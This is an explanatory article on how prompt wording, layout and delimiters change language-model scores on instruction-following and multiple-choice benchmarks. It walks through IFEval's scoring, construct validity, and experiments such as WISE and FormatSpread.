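# How prompt wording and format distort instruction-following scores, and what multi-prompt testing can correct

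## What an instruction-following score measures and what counts as error in it

Instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out a written request. A request usually contains a task, such as explaining a term or drafting an email, and often some conditions on the answer, like staying under 100 words, mentioning a certain name, or leaving out commas. An instruction-following benchmark is a fixed set of such requests with a method for checking whether each answer meets the conditions. Researchers run a model on the whole set and report a percentage, which they use to compare models or training methods.

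That percentage depends on the wording of the prompts as well as on the model. A model that meets a condition under one wording may miss it under another. If each test prompt comes in only one wording, that wording can raise or lower the score. Measuring this effect, and finding out whether testing with several wordings removes it, first requires defining what the score measures and identifying everything that can change it.

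### How IFEval turns answers into a score

IFEval, which researchers at Google and Yale published in November 2023, set the pattern for this kind of test. It uses only requirements that a short program can test, such as a minimum number of words. Each such requirement is a constraint (the paper's term is "verifiable instruction"), and the program that tests it is the checker. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) chose this approach to avoid the problems with the usual ways of grading open-ended answers. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a second group may not reach the same result. A judge model, meaning another language model that does the grading, makes its own mistakes. Some instructions also lack a clear standard, since readers can disagree about whether a text has a funny tone.

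The benchmark has 25 types of constraint. Several set the reply's length in words, sentences or paragraphs. Others deal with keywords and forbidden words, the language of the reply, capital letters, commas, bullet points, or the exact phrase that must end the reply. The team built 541 prompts from these constraints. They first attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple request such as "write an essay". They then used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, and to rephrase the remaining prompts. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

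IFEval words the same constraint differently from prompt to prompt, for example "write 450 to 500 words" in one and "your response must contain 450 to 500 words" in another, but each prompt has only one wording. Zhou and colleagues varied the phrasing because, if all prompts ended in stock phrases, it would be hard to tell whether a model was good at following an instruction or only at following "a certain phrasing" of it.

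IFEval produces four scores. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model satisfies every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints that it satisfies, so a prompt with several constraints can earn partial credit. Both come in a strict and a loose form. Strict scoring applies the checker to the reply exactly as the model wrote it. This rejects some replies that most people would accept: a model told to end an email with a given postscript might put part of it in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type then break the match. Loose scoring applies the checker to eight versions of the reply and accepts the constraint if any of them passes. The eight are the untouched reply and every combination of three edits, which remove the asterisks, the first line and the last line. For a reply $r$, a constraint $c$ and edits $T_1$ to $T_8$,

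$$\text{loose}(r,c) = \max_{t}\ \text{strict}(T_t(r),c),$$

where strict scoring gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

One of the 541 prompts is a riddle: what can you catch but not throw, and what can you throw but not catch? The reply must have fewer than 20 words and contain a title in double angular brackets. Suppose a model replies in three lines. The first, "Sure, here is the answer to your riddle, with a title:", has 11 words. The second is the title, `<<Catch and Throw>>`, which has three words. The last, "You catch a cold, and you throw a party.", has nine. The reply has no asterisks, so only four of the eight versions are distinct.

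| Version of the reply | Words | Fewer than 20 words? | Title present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 23 | No | Yes |
| First line removed | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Last line removed | 14 | Yes | Yes |
| First and last lines removed | 3 | Yes | Yes |

Strict scoring uses only the top row, where the model satisfies one of two constraints and so scores 50% at instruction level and zero at prompt level. Under loose scoring, both constraints have a passing version, so the model scores 100% at both levels, even though the reply a user would receive still has 23 words. Zhou and colleagues warned of this false positive with word counts, so they treat loose scores as a complement to strict ones. The loose formula also checks each constraint separately, so a reply can pass one constraint in one edited version and another in a different version, even if no single version passes both.

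On the full set, GPT-4 reached 76.89% under the harshest of the four scores (prompt-level strict) and 85.37% under the most generous (instruction-level loose). PaLM 2 S, a small Google model of the time, reached 43.07% and 59.11%. Both models are long out of date, but they show how much the scoring rule matters, since the same PaLM 2 S replies give results 16 points apart. Some later work combines the four scores into one. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports their average and describes this as the standard protocol. For the riddle, that average would be 62.5%, which doesn't correspond to anything in particular the model did.

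### Construct, validity and reliability

The percentage of checks a model passes is interesting mainly as evidence of something else. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as a model's capabilities, whereas users mostly care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on any particular mathematics benchmark. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and depression, which nobody can observe directly. They call the ability or trait that a tester wants to measure the construct.

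*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies this vocabulary to language models. The model is the test taker, its capability is the construct, and the benchmark is the test instrument. A researcher's claim about the model is an inference from the score, and that inference may be good or bad. For IFEval, the construct is the ability to do what an instruction states.

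Validity is the quality of that inference. Most later work builds on the account by Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it, rather than to the test itself. For example, IFEval results could be decent evidence that a model keeps to word limits but weak evidence that it will carry out a lawyer's drafting notes.

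Messick named two main threats to validity. One is construct under-representation, which means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. IFEval leaves out every instruction that a simple program cannot check, including the funny tone. It also doesn't check whether the answer is right, so a bracketed title followed by the word "bananas" would satisfy both constraints in the riddle prompt. Later benchmarks such as FollowBench and IFBench have widened the range of constraints, but *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) notes that most benchmarks with program-checkable constraints still centre on English. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence of how well a model follows instructions in Chinese.

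Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite fault, in which scores differ for reasons outside the construct. Messick split it into two kinds. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes a test too hard for some test-takers, as when poor readers who know their history lose marks on a history exam written in dense prose. Construct-irrelevant easiness lets some succeed for the wrong reason. His example is a music sight-reading test in which the examiner happens to pick a piece that some performers have already practiced.

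A prompt's wording could make an instruction-following score too low or too high. Clumsy phrasing may lower the score by causing a model to fail a constraint it would follow if the constraint were stated plainly. Stock phrasing that appeared many times in the training data may raise the score by helping the model follow a constraint it handles badly when worded differently. A tester who has only one score cannot tell which has happened.

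Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on the construct being measured, a matter Messick called "tricky and contentious". Skill at explaining mathematical ideas is a nuisance in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards of the time set as a goal. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and advised designers to measure only the target phenomenon. It lists instruction following among the things that can distort a test of, say, reasoning, because about a fifth of the benchmarks require structured output formats that may be hard for models in their own right. IFEval tests that same skill, so designers of instruction-following benchmarks cannot try to remove every confounder on a general list.

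Reliability is a different property from validity. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (2026) explains that, in testing theory, a test taker's score is one draw from all the scores the same person might have got on repeated measurements with parallel forms of the test. Reliability is the consistency of scores over such replications. A highly reliable test can still mislead. For example, a checker with a bug that counts every hyphenated word twice will reject the same correct replies every time.

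This is why Messick described construct-irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance". "Reliable" here means that the unwanted influence is consistent, so repeating the test does not average it out as it would random noise. Repeating the same prompts shows how much a model's answers vary from run to run, but a tester can learn how wording affects them only by changing the wording too.

### Eight words, asked for in three ways

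A requirement for an answer of exactly eight words makes the problem concrete. IFEval has no such constraint (its word counts are "at least", "around" or "at most"), but Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, built a test suite called WISE with exact counts at its centre. Three of the wordings they compare are these:

- Answer using exactly eight words.
- Do not use more or fewer than eight words.
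- Avoid using any number of words other than eight.

The same checker scores replies to all three sentences. It splits the complete reply at the spaces and passes it if there are exactly eight pieces. For example, "Water boils at lower temperatures on high mountains." passes. If the model puts the heading "Answer:" in front, the count is nine and the reply fails, because WISE has none of IFEval's loose allowances for introductions or formatting.

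Zhan and colleagues call each such phrasing a wording form. They keep the base question, target number, checker and model settings the same across forms, so only the wording or chance can explain a change in compliance (the share of replies that pass the checker). Averaged over eleven models, compliance was about 20 percentage points lower with the third form than with the first. They conclude that a score from a single template reflects both whether a model satisfies the requirement and how well it handles the way that template phrases it.

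### The parts of a single result

A simple equation keeps these influences apart. Zhan and colleagues label every result by model $m$, test item $i$, wording form $f$ and repeated run $j$. With those labels, and in the manner of generalizability theory (the branch of measurement theory that divides error by its source), one can write a single result as a sum:

$$Y_{mifj} = \theta_m + \delta_i + w_{mf} + g_{mif} + \varepsilon_{mifj}$$

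- $\theta_m$ is the ability of the model, the quantity that the tester wants.
- $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the item, written so that a hard item has a negative value. Some questions are awkward to answer in eight words, however one asks.
- $w_{mf}$ is the wording effect: how much this phrasing raises or lowers the model's results over all items.
- $g_{mif}$ is the item-by-prompt interaction, the extra help or harm that this phrasing brings on this item in particular.
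- $\varepsilon_{mifj}$ is run-to-run noise. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can give a seven-word answer now and an eight-word answer a minute later.

A single result is either 1 or 0, so the sum of the first four terms is the probability of a pass, and the noise is the difference between that probability and the actual result. Statisticians often prefer to add such terms on a log-odds scale, which prevents impossible probabilities such as 110%, but the plain sum is accurate enough to show where each influence ends up.

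Averages can completely hide the interaction between question and wording. For example, a model might always pass the first of two questions and always fail the second under wording A, then do the reverse under wording B. Compliance is 50% under both wordings, so the average effect of wording is zero, even though the result on each question depends entirely on the wording.

Now suppose that a tester uses only the first wording, with many items and several runs of each. The model's average score is

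$$\bar{Y}_{m1} = \theta_m + \bar{\delta} + w_{m1} + \bar{g}_{m1} + \bar{\varepsilon}_{m1}.$$

More runs shrink the noise towards zero. More items shrink the average interaction in the same way, because its positive and negative values cancel over a large set, and they bring average difficulty to a steady value that all models share. Neither changes the wording effect $w_{m1}$, which is a constant offset. More data of the same kind therefore gives a very precise estimate of ability plus the offset, but cannot separate the two.

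A precise score from one prompt wording can be misleading. Suppose a model's compliance is 70%, 60% and 50% under three wordings, an average of 60%. A tester who happens to use the first wording and collects 541 independent results will find about 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 66% to 74%. The interval is correct for that wording, but it excludes the average over the three. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, but even an interval calculated from one template would not protect against this error.

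Testing all three wordings shows the same offsets as a 20-point spread between the best and the worst, although the model has not changed. A single wording gives no spread to measure, so the calculation of error can include the wording effect only when the test uses more than one wording.

The offset does less harm in comparisons if it is the same for every model. The difference between two models under one wording is $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ plus the difference between their wording effects. If a phrasing lowers both scores by ten points, the models keep their order and only the level of the scores is wrong. If it lowers the stronger model's score by twenty points and leaves the other's unchanged, the weaker model can score higher. Messick had this sort of unfairness in mind when he wrote of tasks that are irrelevantly difficult for some individuals or groups.

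Educational testers have worked on this for decades under the name of facets. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) defines a facet as a set of similar conditions of measurement. In his example of a writing test, the essay prompts are one facet and the raters another. Different wordings of a prompt fit the definition just as well. A facet is hidden when a testing procedure includes only one of its conditions. *CASMA Research Report 51* (2022), from a measurement research centre at the University of Iowa, states that single conditions almost always bias the estimates of error, and that failure to recognise this is more pervasive than most people in the field admit.

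IFEval's rephrasing step varies the wording from prompt to prompt, so Zhan and colleagues simplify a little when they cite it among benchmarks that commonly express a constraint through one fixed template. This variation should cancel some of the effects of wording in the overall score, but the results don't show how large those effects are. Each item appears in only one wording, so when a model fails an item, the effects of task difficulty, wording and the interaction between them can't be told apart. To separate them, a tester has to give the same model the same item in several wordings.

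### Which wordings belong in the average

The ability $\theta_m$ is the model's level after the wording effects have averaged out to zero, but the equation does not specify which wordings to average over, and the average has no definite value until someone decides. In Brennan's example, the test designer similarly has to decide which essay prompts she would accept as interchangeable. Even the three wordings of the eight-word instruction require such a decision. Few people would ever type "Avoid using any number of words other than eight", so a tester might reasonably leave it out, or might keep it because it is good English.

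The decision also determines how to interpret a low score. Messick noted that reading skill contaminates a test of subject knowledge but becomes relevant if the test is meant to predict performance in work that requires reading. Similarly, if a tester wants to know whether a model can keep its output to a stated length, twenty points lost to an odd phrasing are error, and averaging over wordings is a sensible way to reduce it. If the tester wants to know whether the model does what people ask however they ordinarily phrase it, at least some of those twenty points reflect a real limit in the model's ability, which an average would partly hide. A wording effect is therefore error when the change in wording leaves the requirement and the intended construct unchanged, but not when coping with that change is part of what the tester set out to measure.

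## Experiments that change only the wording of a constraint

*IFEval-Extended* (Kovalevskyi, 2024), an early extension of IFEval, replaced the fixed list of prompts with a generator that can produce thousands of instructions from one base template. This reduces the risk that a model does well only because it has learned the published prompts. GPT-4o and two Llama models handled the simpler instructions well but struggled with those that combined several precise constraints. The generator was not designed to measure the effect of wording. Two generated instructions can differ in what they require as well as in how they phrase it, so a difference in score between them can't be attributed to wording alone.

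WISE, the test suite behind the eight-word example, avoids this problem by changing only the wording.

### How the WISE experiment works

Zhan and colleagues wrote 100 short factual or explanatory requests, such as naming the largest planet in the solar system. Each has a target reply length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, with 25 requests at each length. The team chose questions that have stable answers, need no specialist knowledge and can be answered at any of the four lengths. They stated the length requirement in several wordings for each request and collected three replies from each model for each combination, or 300 replies per model for each wording. Because every request appears with every wording, no wording can score lower just because it came with harder questions.

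The thirteen models came from seven providers and ranged from small models such as GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Zhan and colleagues ran them in June 2026 without a system prompt (the standing instructions that an application usually adds). They used a low randomness setting for nine models and whatever settings the provider accepted for the other four. They also turned off GPT-5.5's reasoning step, so they didn't test how well it does when it can draft an answer and count the words first.

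Each reply could have at most 120 tokens (words or word fragments). A twelve-word answer needs far fewer, so the cap should affect only replies that had already failed by running too long.

Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, mostly returned about three words, whatever the target. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.7 words when the target was five and 2.9 when it was twelve. It passed 30.4% of the time at five words and never at the longer targets. A model that almost always fails under every wording can't show much of a wording effect, so Zhan and colleagues left both models out of the primary analysis, which covers the other eleven.

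The reason for the short replies is unclear. None of the saved replies was longer than 15 tokens, so there is no sign that the 120-token cap cut them off. But the team had not kept the raw responses or the codes that show why each reply ended, and they could not rule out that their software had saved only part of what the models returned. Hidden reasoning could also have used most of the 120 tokens, leaving only a few for visible words.

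### Six ways to ask for an exact number of words

The main experiment compares six sentences, in which N stands for the target word count. The last column gives the average number of words by which replies missed the target, counting exact replies as zero.

| Wording form | Compliance (%) | Difference from the first form (points) | 95% interval | Average error (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5 | – | – | 0.71 |
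| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0 | −10.4 | −17.1 to −4.4 | 1.00 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8 | −8.6 | −14.6 to −2.6 | 0.91 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9 | −20.5 | −29.0 to −12.9 | 2.96 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9 | −2.6 | −6.3 to 3.2 | 0.83 |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1 | +0.7 | −2.2 to 4.5 | 0.67 |

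The intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by recalculating a result on many random resamples of the data. Zhan and colleagues drew 2,000 resamples, each time choosing providers at random, then models within those providers, then tasks within those models. This makes the intervals wide, because they allow for how much the result might change with a different set of models. When the team kept the eleven models fixed and resampled only the tasks, the interval for "Avoid using any number of words other than N" narrowed to between −23.1 and −17.8 points. The drop is therefore fairly certain for these models but less certain for others.

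With five comparisons against the same baseline, a convincing difference is also more likely to appear by chance. Zhan and colleagues applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when a study makes several comparisons. The drops for "Do not", "Never" and "Avoid using any number" remained significant, but the small differences for the last two forms in the table did not.

Leaving out the two Gemini models makes the largest effect look somewhat bigger. Average compliance under "Avoid using any number of words other than N" is 20.5 points below the plain form for the other eleven models, and 17.5 points below for all thirteen.

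Negation doesn't explain the results in the table well, even though earlier research found that language models often handle negated statements badly. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" has a double negative, yet models followed it about as often as the plain instruction. The two sentences that begin with "Avoid" differ by 18 points.

### Sentence length and the position of the number

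The six sentences differ in several ways at once. Compared with the plain instruction, "Avoid using any number of words other than N" is longer, contains a negative idea and puts the number at the end. Zhan and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate some of these features. It adds two sentences without negation, one longer than the plain instruction and one with the number at the end. The averages cover nine models and exclude Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.6, whose original settings the team could not match. The last two columns give results for two individual models.

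| Wording form | Nine-model average (%) | Difference (points) and 95% interval | Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9 | – | 80.7 | 49.3 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2 | −6.7 (−9.2 to −4.3) | 64.3 | 34.7 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7 | −18.2 (−21.3 to −15.1) | 35.7 | 21.7 |
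| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8 | −21.1 (−24.4 to −17.9) | 83.0 | 5.0 |

An ordinary affirmative sentence with the number at the end lowered scores by 18.2 points, almost as much as the "Avoid" sentence did, so negation can't be the cause of that drop. For example, when GPT-4.1 mini had to say in five words what H2O is commonly called, it answered "H2O is commonly called water." under the plain instruction but "H2O is called water." when the number came last.

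However, the near-tie between the last two averages depends heavily on one model. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 45 points when the number moved to the end of an affirmative sentence and none under the "Avoid" sentence. The other eight models average about 37% with the number at the end and 28% with "Avoid", a gap of roughly nine points. For most of these models, something about the "Avoid" sentence probably lowers scores beyond the effect of the number's late position. It could be the negative idea, the phrase "other than" or the oddness of the sentence. Zhan and colleagues attribute the loss to several properties together and acknowledge that they didn't test every combination, which would be necessary to separate their effects.

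Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did about as well with the number at the end as with the plain instruction, but lost around 15 points under "Avoid". Position had a large effect on Opus, so a tester's conclusion about how much it matters would depend on which of the three models they used.

### More ways to say "avoid" and "except"

The result for "Avoid using any number of words other than N" might be peculiar to that sentence. To check, Zhan and colleagues ran a third experiment on the eleven models with four new sentences of the same general kind. They repeated the plain instruction as a baseline, and it scored 49.2%, compared with 49.5% the first time. The last column shows how often a change of wording reversed the order of two models.

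| Wording form | Compliance (%) | Difference (points) and 95% interval | Too short (%) | Too long (%) | Model pairs reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.2 | – | 31.5 | 19.3 | – |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 27.9 | −21.3 (−29.1 to −14.0) | 33.7 | 38.4 | 18.5 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words. | 34.0 | −15.2 (−23.2 to −9.6) | 52.1 | 13.9 | 7.4 |
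| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N. | 25.2 | −23.9 (−32.3 to −16.6) | 40.1 | 34.6 | 16.4 |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7 | −30.5 (−38.9 to −22.6) | 44.0 | 37.3 | 24.1 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9 | −12.2 (−18.1 to −6.1) | 49.2 | 13.8 | 12.7 |

All five sentences did worse than the plain instruction, and all five differences remained significant after the Holm correction. The result for "Avoid using any number" therefore does not depend on a single template, although the loss ranges from 12 to 30 points.

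WISE tests eleven alternatives to the plain instruction across the three experiments. Three keep the phrase "exactly N words" intact, and their average compliance stays within seven points of the plain form. The eight that break up or replace the phrase all lose more than eight points. This may be because models have seen that phrase far more often in training than "no word count except N". Zhan and colleagues didn't test this, and other differences between the sentences could produce the same pattern.

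The wording also changes how replies fail. Under "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words", most failing replies are too short. Under "Avoid using any number of words other than N", roughly as many are too long as too short. Asked to name the largest planet in five words, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Jupiter is the largest planet." under the plain instruction, but under "Avoid using any number" it added "here" at the end, which made six. DeepSeek Chat answered the same question with the single word "Jupiter" under "Use no word count except N". Under that wording, 9.3% of replies were one or two words long, compared with 0.5% under the plain instruction.

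In some of these failures, the model seems to have answered the question and ignored the length. "Jupiter" is a natural reply to someone who hasn't specified a length, as is "The capital of France is Paris.", which GPT-4o mini gave when the target was five words. In other failures, the model seems to have tried to count and failed. Unwanted introductions such as "Here is" can't explain the differences, because they appeared in fewer than 0.4% of replies under every wording.

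### Changes in the ranking of models

The losses in WISE vary widely between models, so the wording also affects which model ranks first. Under "Use no word count except N", Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 24.0%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 56.3% to 41.7%. Opus dropped from first place to fifth, Sonnet rose from fourth to first, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. GPT-5.5 was the only model in the top three under both wordings.

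Eleven models form 55 pairs. Under "Use no word count except N", one pair tied, and 13 of the other 54 (24.1%) reversed their order from the plain instruction. The largest move by a single model was under "Avoid using any number of words other than N", where Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from sixth to last with 4.0% compliance. The top three were unchanged under that wording.

Some reversals would happen even without a change of wording. Five of the eleven models scored between 52% and 58% under the plain instruction, and chance can easily reorder models that are so close. Zhan and colleagues' model-by-model results include two runs of the plain instruction, and 5 of the 55 pairs of models (9.1%) changed order between them. "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" reversed only 7.4% of pairs, no more than repeating the plain instruction did, and the 12.7% for "no length other than N words" is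 only slightly higher. The 24.1% for "Use no word count except N" is much harder to attribute to chance, because its 95% interval runs from 17.0% to 36.4%. Opus's drop is also far too large to be noise, since its score under the plain instruction changed by less than two points between runs.

### Keywords, ranges and structured output

An exact word count is an unusually hard constraint, so Zhan and colleagues also tested three others, each in a plain version, a "do not" version and an "avoid" version. The averages below cover six models because the team ran fewer models on these tests and again excluded Gemini.

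| Constraint | Plain form (%) | "Do not" form (%) | "Avoid" form (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a given keyword exactly once | 77.4 | 55.3 | 44.3 |
| Write between 8 and 12 words | 89.4 | 85.8 | 80.6 |
| Return only valid JSON with the requested fields | 13.1 | 16.1 | 20.6 |

The keyword test shows the largest effect. The keyword never appears in the question, and the checker passes a reply if the word occurs exactly once. Compliance fell by 33.2 points under the "avoid" form (95% interval 29.1 to 37.3). Nearly all of the extra failures were replies that left the word out. In a version of the analysis that includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of replies without the keyword rose from 22.8% to 58.9%, while repeated use became rarer. Some models may have read the sentence as a ban on the word. Zhan and colleagues had people check the meaning of the word-count sentences only, so they didn't test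 whether human readers would make the same mistake. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, but Claude Haiku 4.5, which did so badly when "avoid" came with a word count, lost one point, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained three.

The range test is the easiest of the three, because a reply can miss its intended length by a word or two and still pass. The "do not" form had no clear effect, and the "avoid" form lowered scores by 8.8 points on average. Models again differed widely, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring at least 98.7% under every wording while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 73.7% to 49.3%. Wording has less room to change the result when the target is looser, which is relevant to IFEval because its length limits are looser.

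JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange structured data. Compliance was low under all three wordings because most models wrapped their answer in code-block markers, the rows of backticks that make a chat window display text as code. The checker requires the whole reply to be valid JSON, so it rejected these answers even when the data inside was correct. Both Claude models scored zero under every wording, for this reason or similar ones.

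Average compliance with the JSON constraint was highest under the "avoid" form, the reverse of the results for word counts. Zhan and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction of a wording effect depends on the constraint, but the evidence for a reversal is weak. GPT-4o mini rose from 7.0% to 55.0%, which alone is enough to account for the whole increase in the six-model average. DeepSeek Chat, the only model that usually returned clean JSON, fell from 70.7% to 62.3%. The test establishes only that one model added the code-block markers much less often after a change of wording, on a constraint that involves no counting.

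### How much wording matters in ordinary prompts

Within WISE, wording is clearly a cause of the differences in compliance. The matched design rules out question difficulty and scoring changes as explanations for a drop of 20 or 30 points, and repeated runs of the plain instruction gave nearly identical averages.

These results don't show how much wording affects compliance for the prompts people usually write, because Zhan and colleagues composed the sentences themselves to cover a range of grammatical constructions and didn't measure how often users write each one. If 95 out of 100 people wrote "Answer using exactly N words" and the other five wrote "Avoid using any number of words other than N", average compliance would be 48.5%, one point below the score for the plain instruction. Giving equal weight to the six sentences in the main experiment produces an average of 42.5%, seven points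 below. Both averages use the same measurements and differ only in the assumed frequency of each wording.

WISE also covers a narrow set of tasks. All of its prompts are in English, and most require very short answers. The average model satisfies its main constraint about half the time, so the score has plenty of room to move in either direction.

Paraphrases of IFEval prompts are closer to normal use, but the experiments with them are less controlled. In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a method for combining the weights of a model good at step-by-step reasoning with those of a model good at following instructions. To test whether the combined model had merely adapted to particular phrasings, they selected 200 IFEval prompts and had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each. They defined robustness as the score on the 600 paraphrases divided by the score on the 200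 originals, so a value of 1 means that paraphrasing did not change the overall score.

| Model | Original prompts (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (instruction model) | 65.71 | 64.16 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | 57.86 | 50.85 | 0.88 |
| Combined model | 61.29 | 61.81 | 1.01 |

Only the reasoning model's score dropped noticeably, by about seven points. Huang and colleagues conclude that the combined model's improvement doesn't come from overfitting to specific phrasings. That is plausible, but they give no margins of error for these scores and don't describe checking that the paraphrases kept the original requirements. If GPT-4o changed "at least 300 words" to "about 300 words", a sensible reply of 290 words would fail. But faulty paraphrases probably don't explain most of the reasoning model's loss, since they should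 have lowered the other two models' scores too.

The combined model also had an advantage in this test, because Huang and colleagues had used 365 examples based on IFEval to decide how strongly to blend each part of the two models. Its score of 1.01 therefore shows that it handles new phrasings of a familiar kind of prompt, but is weaker evidence of how well it follows instructions from other sources.

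Another rewriting of IFEval produced an even smaller change. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) needed prompts that separated the task from the constraints, so it used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the benchmark with the constraints in a separate list. All three scores reported for the baseline model fell by less than one point, for example from 74.4% to 73.5%. This rewriting changed the layout as well as the wording, and the two changes could have had opposite effects.

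These small differences don't contradict WISE. Zhan and colleagues attached the same sentence to all 100 questions, so any harm it did affected the whole score. A language model that paraphrases hundreds of prompts will word each one a little differently, and some versions will help while others hurt. It's also unlikely to write many sentences as awkward as "Use no word count except N". Because gains and losses cancel out in an average, a robustness ratio can be near 1 even when results change on many individual prompts.

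## Experiments on formatting, delimiters and the order of constraints

A prompt's layout can change while its words stay the same. A writer can put a colon or a line break after a label, separate examples with commas or semicolons, or list the conditions on an answer in a different order. The best-known experiments on layout measure how often a model picks the right answer from a fixed set of options, not how well it follows instructions, so their figures don't apply directly to a benchmark like IFEval. There is less evidence from IFEval's own constraints and checkers, and it covers the order of the constraints and the way a prompt separates them from the task.

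### FormatSpread's search for the best and worst layout

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, a program that estimates how much a model's accuracy varies across equivalent prompt layouts. It uses few-shot prompts, each with an instruction, one or more solved examples and then the question.

To decide which layouts are equivalent, the team wrote a grammar, a set of rules for building layouts from parts. The basic part is a field, which has a label, a separator and a slot for text. In "Passage: [text] || Answer: [text]", a colon and a space separate each label from its text, and the double bar joins the two fields. The grammar allows changes to the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of labels and the numbering of options, for example from (A) to [A]. It doesn't allow "Text" in place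 of "Passage", because a synonym might alter the meaning. It also rules out some unnatural combinations, such as a line break after each label when the fields themselves share a line.

For a set of equivalent layouts $p_1, \dots, p_n$, a dataset $D$ and an accuracy measure $m$, the spread is the gap between the best and the worst:

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

Testing 320 layouts on 1,000 questions would take 320,000 model calls for a single task. FormatSpread avoids most of these calls by using Thompson sampling, which divides a limited number of trials among many options. For each layout, it keeps a probability distribution over the layout's true accuracy. In every round it draws a random value from each distribution, tests the layout with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions, and updates that layout's distribution. A layout with 14 right answers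 out of 20 will usually draw a higher value than one with 8 out of 20, so it gets more questions. The weaker layout still draws the higher value occasionally, so it can recover if its early score was bad luck. FormatSpread spends half its budget on finding the best layout and half on finding the worst.

Sclar and colleagues tested 53 tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice and 34 text classification. With ten layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 points. The largest spread, 76 points, came from LLaMA-2-13B, a Meta model released in 2023, and was very unusual at about ten times the median. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

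A spread is also the difference between the highest and lowest scores, so it tends to grow as a tester tries more layouts. It is therefore not directly comparable to the WISE results, which compare one wording with another. Sclar and colleagues found that spreads also depend on the scoring rule. They usually checked which valid answer the model rated most probable, and spreads were even larger when the reply had to begin with the expected answer.

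Changing the layout can reverse which of two models scores higher, which is more worrying than the typical spread. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both differences were statistically significant. Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another, so testing every model with the same layout doesn't make the comparison fair.

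Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (training on requests paired with good answers) didn't remove the spread. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models and found that size, examples and fine-tuning reduce sensitivity. The two findings are compatible, since an effect can shrink without disappearing, but the 2026 paper measured changes inside the models rather than changes in accuracy.

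### A single character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the delimiter, the character that separates one solved example from the next. They tried 30 delimiters, including the line break, comma, hash and question mark. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each model's scores with its best and worst delimiters on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (many academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

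| Model (instruction-tuned) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.0 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

Su and colleagues report a 23.5-point gap for Qwen on MMLU, but their full results include a lower score, with the dollar sign as the delimiter, which makes the gap 25.0 points.

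The same model can be very sensitive on one benchmark and barely sensitive on another. The larger model was not consistently less sensitive. The 70B Llama model had smaller gaps than the 8B model on MMLU and ARC-Challenge but a larger gap on CommonsenseQA.

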